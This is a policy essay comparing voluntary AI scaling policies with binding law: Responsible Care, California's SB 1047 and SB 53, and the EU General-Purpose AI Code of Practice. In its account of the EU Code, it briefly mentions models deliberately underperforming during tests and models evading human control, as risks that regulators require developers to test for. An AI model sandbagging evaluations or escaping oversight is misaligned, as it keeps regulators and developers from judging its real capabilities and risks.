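The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Public trust in chemical companies had fallen sharply after several accidents, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices.

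The codes set out how companies should manage pollution but not how far they had to reduce it. Each company set its own targets, as AI developers set their own capability thresholds. Each company also assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside body had to verify the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

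King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which manufacturers must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, calculated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

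Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier branches. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox had expected both patterns, since companies with a poor record or a famous name gain the most when the industry's reputation improves.

Membership did not speed up improvement. In the simpler statistical comparisons, members reduced their emissions relative to the rest of the industry more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms or facilities, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is a weak test. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it did not help them.

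The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990 than before because non-members sped up, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also consider a less damaging explanation of the members' results, which is that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

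The programme changed later. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply to the research that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says later research was more favourable, finding that participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

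He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. A company would need to reduce that concern to forestall a law, but investors might have valued the reduction for other reasons, such as fewer lawsuits or disputes with neighbours of chemical plants. The share prices therefore do not show that the programme kept any law from passing.

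For contrast, King and Lenox point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body through which American nuclear operators regulate one another. Earlier research had credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It could rely on a government regulator with real powers. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Voluntary rules and law worked together there, as Christiano and Hubinger hoped they would for AI.

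### From pollution to AI

King and Lenox could compare companies because a federal law already required them to report their emissions. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is a difficult case because there is no measure like yearly emissions for the disasters that scaling policies aim to prevent. A developer may go for years without a catastrophe because its safeguards are good or because its models were never dangerous enough to need them. There are also too few frontier developers for the kind of statistics King and Lenox used. Responsible Care is therefore a reason to distrust unchecked promises in general, but it cannot show how well any particular developer keeps its own.

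The survey experiments would be easier to adapt. Researchers could tell one group of legislators about the companies' scaling policies, tell another group nothing, and ask both whether they would support mandatory audits or a legal stop condition. They could vary how many companies they say have a policy, to see where between half and all of the companies the effect begins. They could also tell some legislators that a company had since loosened its policy. If support for a law then returned to its earlier level, a broken promise would do less lasting damage than in the worked example, where citizens had run out of time to campaign.

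Even a large effect in such an experiment would not prove that scaling policies had delayed a particular bill, because companies can also delay bills without promising anything. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries held off regulation by insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify it. They argue that similar demands for evidence could now delay AI rules, including rules that would help produce that evidence.

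## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have written much of a typical scaling policy into California law. According to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, he called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. Both chambers passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Several developers, their trade associations and the governor gave their reasons in writing, so readers can check whether any of them used voluntary commitments as an argument against the bill.

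### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

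Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and switching off every copy and modified version the developer controlled. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, which safeguards it would use, and when it would carry out a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to follow the protocol as written and publish it with redactions.

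These provisions closely resembled a scaling policy, except that the bill did not tell developers to set capability thresholds. It went further than the policies by requiring developers to take reasonable care against critical harm. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, or from using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. This substantive duty worked as a stop condition. Anthropic decided when the stop condition in its own policy applied, but under SB 1047 a court could have decided.

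The prohibition did not cover training. An earlier version was stricter, judging by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, which complained in May that developers would have to make "a positive safety determination" before they began training a model.

From 2026, developers would also have needed a third-party audit every year, which Anthropic's policy did not yet require. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could sue over any violation. If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

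A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol and compared it with those of companies with similarly powerful models. One company's strict protocol could therefore have been used as evidence against a laxer rival. If every company had written a weak protocol, though, the comparison would have achieved little.

### The changes Anthropic asked for

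The Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 when Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of an Assembly committee on 23 July. Anthropic said it did not support the bill as written, but would if the Assembly made all the changes the company proposed.

Anthropic used its scaling policy to argue both that a law was needed and that SB 1047 should be weaker. It said the bill's protocols were similar in spirit to its own policy and to those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had applied its policy to two major product launches and found it effective and not too burdensome, which is the kind of evidence that supporters of scaling policies had hoped to give legislators. But Anthropic also reported that the first launch had exposed many ambiguities in the policy, even though its leaders had spent months drafting it. It concluded that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough for a state to prescribe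 them.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company for inadequate precautions before anything has gone wrong. It wanted the law to require developers to publish a protocol but let them choose its contents. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If defects in a company's protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

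Anthropic argued that this would use developers' superior knowledge and remove the need for a new agency. It also thought the approach should appeal to people who considered catastrophe unlikely, since they could decline to prepare for it at their own risk. But the damages from a catastrophe could far exceed what a company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make it careful enough. The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement.

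In August the Assembly adopted some of the changes. A comparison of Anthropic's letter with the final bill shows a compromise:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | No division, but a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and new powers for an existing agency |
| Narrow the state's powers to act before harm occurs | Fines for unsafe conduct only after harm or if a threat is imminent, but court orders possible for any violation |
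| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Included |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
| Remove the duty of computing providers to check customers' identities | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was not certain. It pointed out that some companies still had no policy, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. It remained worried about the mandatory audits and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower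 law that followed, and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

These events come close to testing Karnofsky's prediction that legislators with strong political support would treat an industry-backed scheme as a minimum. The bill passed the Senate almost unanimously but lost some of its strictest provisions after Anthropic objected, citing experience with its own policy. This supports Campos's prediction that companies would push for weak rules. But political support for the bill may have been weaker than the Senate vote suggests, since the governor vetoed even the softened version. Anthropic also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply them, and it did not claim that its policy made a law unnecessary.

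### The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. All three had signed the Seoul commitments in May, though only OpenAI and Google had published scaling policies by then.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security. It said that federal agencies had the expertise and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. OpenAI also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

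Google's objections were mostly economic. Its head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote in June that the bill would undercut innovation while doing little about known risks, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI.

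Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models so that anyone can modify them. It argued that developers would stop publishing weights if they feared being held responsible for what others did with their models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, also objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, and that industry and governments were still working together to choose the benchmarks.

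Meta's second objection had some merit, since Anthropic agreed that the science was immature. But only weeks earlier Meta had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and it could not apply those without tests either. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), some employees of leading AI companies called it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

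### Did anyone cite voluntary commitments?

OpenAI, which opposed the bill, pointed out that the White House had secured voluntary commitments on safety and testing from leading developers in July 2023. It said these had reinforced its existing practices and helped to standardise safety work across the industry. It cited them as one example of federal progress, alongside President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress, but did not mention its own scaling policy.

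In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of business groups, urged legislators to vote against the bill. The coalition said that it favoured a national approach and that many of its members had signed the White House commitments for this reason. In its letter asking Newsom for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the commitments again and said it would support "something similar" in California, through an executive order or a bill the following year.

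These letters are direct evidence that opponents used voluntary action to argue against a law. They are weaker evidence against scaling policies in particular, because the opponents cited the White House commitments instead. Those commitments were a minor part of their case, which was mainly about federal authority, liability and harm to innovation.

Wiener answered the argument from voluntary commitments by telling legislators, as quoted by CalMatters, that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they will face. This is the same problem as the withdrawn promise in the economists' models. The federal alternative was also uncertain, since Congress had not yet passed a law and the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order.

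In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted any law to rest on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He did not mention voluntary commitments or company policies.

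Newsom rejected some of the opponents' arguments outright, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that it might have to act without Congress, and that "safety protocols must be adopted". As an alternative, he pointed to government work on AI risk rather than promises by companies, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by his own administration.

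The message therefore counts against the strong form of the forestalling charge. It does not settle the matter, because a governor need not state all his reasons in public, and lobbying may still have influenced him. Three weeks before the veto, the Chamber had also complained that the bill defined dangerous models by computing power and cost instead of capability. But this criticism was common, and Newsom could have heard it from many others.

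### Liability, particular provisions or any state law

The stated objections to the bill only partly support the view that developers with scaling policies were happy to make promises until a law made them liable for the consequences. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what companies were worried about. Meta and the Chamber objected to liability for other people's use of a model. OpenAI's letter did not mention liability, and Anthropic wanted liability after a catastrophe to be the core of the law. It objected to the state judging its precautions before any harm had occurred.

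Developers may instead have accepted codification and objected only to particular provisions. Anthropic's behaviour supports this reading, because the company proposed detailed changes and viewed the bill more favourably once the Assembly had adopted some of them. OpenAI's does not, because the company opposed the amended bill and offered no changes that would have won its support. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. This was slightly unfair, since OpenAI had objected to giving state bodies responsibility for national security risks, but that objection would apply to almost any state law on catastrophic risk.

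OpenAI said it wanted federal regulation instead, so the federal bills it supported are a good test of whether it accepted codification. In its letter, OpenAI named three bills, which would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widened access to AI research resources, and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or hold back a dangerous one.

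## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, thirteen experts began drafting detailed safety rules for the most capable AI models on behalf of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU had already passed the AI Act, the law behind those rules, so it was too late for developers to argue that no law was needed. But they could still influence what they would have to do to comply.

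### A binding law and a voluntary code

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, transparency and copyright duties apply to models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, and safety duties apply above 10^25. SB 1047 would have started at 10^26, so the EU's safety duties reach models trained with a tenth as much computation.

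Models above the higher threshold count as having "systemic risk". Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires developers of such models to test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Developers must therefore reduce the risks as well as describe them, but the Act does not specify which tests are sufficient or how much risk may remain.

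Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such details. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, and only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

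Signing the Code is voluntary. If a company signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code, an approach that European Commission (2025) presented as more predictable and less burdensome. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act. Article 55 requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" unless it follows an official European standard.

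The Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that follow European standards, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore overstates signatories' legal protection when it describes them as having that presumption.

### The safety chapter step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that a developer must complete before releasing a model in the EU. One example is a company building a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

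The company first needs a safety and security framework, the Code's equivalent of a scaling policy. The framework must explain how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need at each level of risk, and who is responsible for them. It must also estimate when the company's models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving the framework.

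The company may change its framework, but it must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. It must keep the framework at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that developers accept among themselves. At least once a year, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. A signatory therefore has less freedom to loosen its policy than a company bound only by its own promise.

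Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, it works out how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test.

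The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For biological weapons, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or attackers find a way around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become unacceptable soon, the company may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may also have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

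This rule is a stop condition that covers development as well as release, whereas the final version of SB 1047 did not prohibit training. In practice, it is likely to be weaker during development, because the Code requires only lighter tests then and a full assessment before release. But it has no exception for a developer that fears a less careful rival, an exception Campos had criticised in METR's proposal.

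Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so the Code only partly answers Campos's complaint that scaling policies lack a stated risk tolerance. A company must state its criteria and justify them to the AI Office, but it may call a risk "moderate" instead of giving a probability. CSET sees an advantage in setting the criteria beforehand, because the company then cannot adjust them to suit a particular release. This protection is limited because the company can revise its framework between releases.

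The Code leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the company, as long as they can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. It is more specific about security. The company must protect its model against threats from its own staff and from the model itself, and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also consider any other attackers it expects. The minimum list of threats does not include foreign governments, although Anthropic had promised in its first policy that a state could steal an ASL-3 model only at significant expense.

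Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one or the company searched early for qualified testers and found none. In the second case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find.

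Such tests differ from a third-party audit of the company's conduct. Outsiders who discover that a model can help make a weapon might still not know whether the company followed its own framework. The Code calls for outside checks of the company's risk management only "as appropriate".

The company must normally send the AI Office a report justifying its decision to release the model by the time the release happens. The report includes the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

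A company has two days to file a first report if its released model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A company must publish summaries of its framework and reports only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny. Scaling policies had the opposite weakness, since anyone could read them but no regulator was entitled to the evidence behind them.

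### How much came from scaling policies

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 is a useful comparison because it appeared a year before the drafting began.

| Part of the process | Anthropic's first policy | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses, and a full assessment before release |
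| Capability thresholds | AI Safety Levels, including a level beyond the company's existing models | Measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Margin for error | Tests should flag a model a sixfold increase in compute before it becomes dangerous | An "appropriate" safety margin |
| Stop condition | Anthropic decides whether it applies | The developer decides, and justifies its decision to the AI Office |
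| Outside checks | External audits, in a tentative sketch for a later level | Independent testing, with two exceptions |

The Code's thresholds and safety margin are the best evidence that it borrowed from scaling policies, because they are its most distinctive parts. Under both the Code and the policies, a company defines levels of danger by what a model can do, plans safeguards for levels that no model has reached, and leaves a margin for error.

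Other parts of the Code probably came from sources other than scaling policies. The AI Act itself requires incident reports and cybersecurity. The Code's rules on who must manage risks within a company reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Those industries divided up such responsibilities long before scaling policies existed.

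A measure can appear in one company's policy without being common practice. CSET judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". It cited assessments that found companies had almost never defined an acceptable level of risk, and that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. The Code could therefore have taken many of its ideas from the policies and still required most developers to do much more. Some developers might not have carried out the measures in their own policies.

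Matches between the Code and newer company policies are harder to interpret, because the companies may have copied the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the policies of several developers. The versions it uses from OpenAI and Anthropic date from April and May 2025, after the third draft of the Code. Those from Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind appeared after the final text.

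METR (2025) also published a sample framework for developers that drew mainly on the Code and secondarily on company policies. By then, ideas were passing from the Code back to the companies. Anthropic has claimed that its policy informed the Code, and the similarities between the Code and the 2023 version of that policy make this plausible. They do not show whether the drafters took the ideas from Anthropic, another developer or METR.

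### Attempts to avoid a law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first scaling policy, so the policies cannot explain the decision to legislate. Legislators added general-purpose models to the Act later, but they began that work before the policies existed.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) described a campaign by technology companies, particularly American ones, to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, drew on documents it had obtained and interviews with Brussels insiders. The report came out in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy, so companies were already resisting the rules when they had no scaling policy to offer in their place.

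In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy made a more direct attempt to replace the rules. They jointly proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that developers would have had to follow a code, initially with no system of sanctions. The three governments opposed statutory rules for these models and proposed the codes for an interim period, instead of "untested norms", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

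This was an attempt to forestall binding duties, because the governments wanted self-regulation instead. But scaling policies probably did not inspire it. TechInformed reports that the three governments believed the danger comes from how people use AI, and that the Act should regulate those uses. Scaling policies assume instead that a model's capabilities can make it dangerous, whatever product it later becomes part of. The governments wanted developers to publish model cards, which are documents describing a model, and this is a much weaker measure than a promise to stop.

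The companies behind the proposal also make a link to scaling policies less likely. European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha had pressed for lighter rules, and neither was among the twelve companies with a published policy in METR's 2025 list. General enthusiasm for voluntary commitments after the UK summit may still have made the proposal seem more respectable, but that is speculation.

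The three governments did not get their way, since the final Act contains binding duties and fines for breaking them. The Act kept codes as a way to show compliance, and the dispute moved to what the Code should contain.

### Lobbying over the drafts

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). About 1,000 participants could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl investigated the process using internal interviews and lobbying papers. They found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages", including better access to the drafting, and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews (2025) reported.

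Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to innovation. The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

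*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups also claimed that the consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest. The groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. They also said that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

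The European Commission described the process more favourably in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), emphasising that the thirteen experts were independent and that civil society, academics and smaller firms had contributed alongside the developers. This does not answer the complaint about unequal access, because a few companies can have better opportunities to change a draft even if a thousand people can comment on it.

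In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts who chaired the drafting groups invited written comments from all participants and promised to use them to improve the text. After the final version appeared, defenders of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but still considered it the best framework of its kind.

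The public can compare successive drafts of the Code for evidence of what was lost, whereas critics who claim that a law would otherwise have been stricter usually have to imagine the stricter version. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights organisation, objected that the latest draft had placed discrimination and privacy on an optional list of risks. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) made a similar objection, pointing out that an international scientific report on AI safety had treated such harms as well established.

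According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), some members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that the legislators had agreed. The final Code still leaves discrimination and privacy out of the four risks that every company must assess, but companies must consider both when they look for other systemic risks.

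This change brought the Code closer to scaling policies, which focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks and have little to do with discrimination. It is some evidence for the weak form of the critics' claim, that company practice influences the content of law, but it does not show that companies caused the change. CDT attributed it to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's most advanced capabilities. The drafters could have reached that reading without pressure from developers.

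The lobbying did not remove the stop condition or the requirement for outside testing. Both directly affect the most advanced models and go further than many companies' policies did.

### Who signed and who refused

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported about 26 initial signatories to the code on 1 August 2025. The Commission's page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately because it signed only the safety chapter. xAI must therefore show in other ways that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright.

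Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Despite its promise in Seoul and its own published policy, Meta refused a code that would have let a regulator examine how it set and applied risk thresholds. It is still subject to the Act, and UGGC Avocats expects companies outside the Code to face stricter checks.

Of the twelve companies with a published policy in METR's 2025 list, seven signed at least the safety chapter. The other five, Magic, Naver, G42, NVIDIA and Meta, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. IBM and Mistral signed the Code but are not on METR's list. If either releases a model with systemic risk, the Code now requires it to write a framework, although it may not have to publish the whole document.

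OpenAI and Google signed the Code less than a year after opposing SB 1047, which also contained a stop condition. Signing the Code was a different choice from supporting SB 1047, so it counts less against Campos's prediction that companies would resist strong rules than it seems to. The AI Act would apply to them whether they signed or not, and signing promised easier dealings with the regulator. The Code also let them set their own criteria for acceptable risk, while under SB 1047 a California court could have judged whether a risk was unreasonable.

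Signing the Code at least makes it harder for companies to claim that frameworks, outside tests and reports to a regulator are unworkable. OpenAI proposed that California treat signatories as complying with the state's own requirements.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The safety duties applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation was about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered.

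The EU kept its August 2026 date for enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that overlaps with scaling policies, but postponed other parts. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

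The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. One set concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

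Accounts of the requests differ on two details. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mondaq describes them as legally binding, whereas Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request, but it can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.

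A request for information comes before any formal proceedings and does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It could then compare the results with the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. No outsider had the power to do this under a voluntary scaling policy.

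## California's SB 53

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must have a scaling policy and follow it, but the company decides what to promise in it. Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

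### Who the law covers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training has ended.

Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant would therefore count as large. The law requires only large frontier developers to have a framework.

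The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first policy did.

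SB 53's definition excludes harms from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

### What developers must write and report

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company. But it only has to describe the company's approach to each. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says developers must disclose "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", so a company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by disclosing that.

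Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see this as flexibility, because companies can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices. The drawback of that flexibility is clearer when the law is compared with Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| Element | Anthropic's first policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | AI Safety Levels | The developer sets and describes its own |
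| Testing schedule | Every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute | **None**, but a summary of assessments with each release |
| Safeguards | Listed for ASL-3 | The developer chooses and describes its own |
| Stop condition | No training or release until the safeguards are ready | **None** |
| Minimum standard of safety | Anthropic's own | **None** |
| Third-party audit | Only in a tentative sketch for ASL-4 | **None** |
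| Changes to the policy | Need the board's approval | Need publication and a justification within 30 days |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, which makes any stop condition in that framework enforceable. Most of the policies in METR's 2025 comparison had a stop condition for deployment, so the law could make several of these voluntary conditions binding for as long as the companies keep them. It doesn't require a company to add a stop condition, forbid the release of a dangerous model, or limit how much risk a company may take. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, since each additional promise is another way to break the law.

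When a frontier developer of any size releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies often already publish much of this in a "system card", a document released with a new model, and the law accepts a system card as the report.

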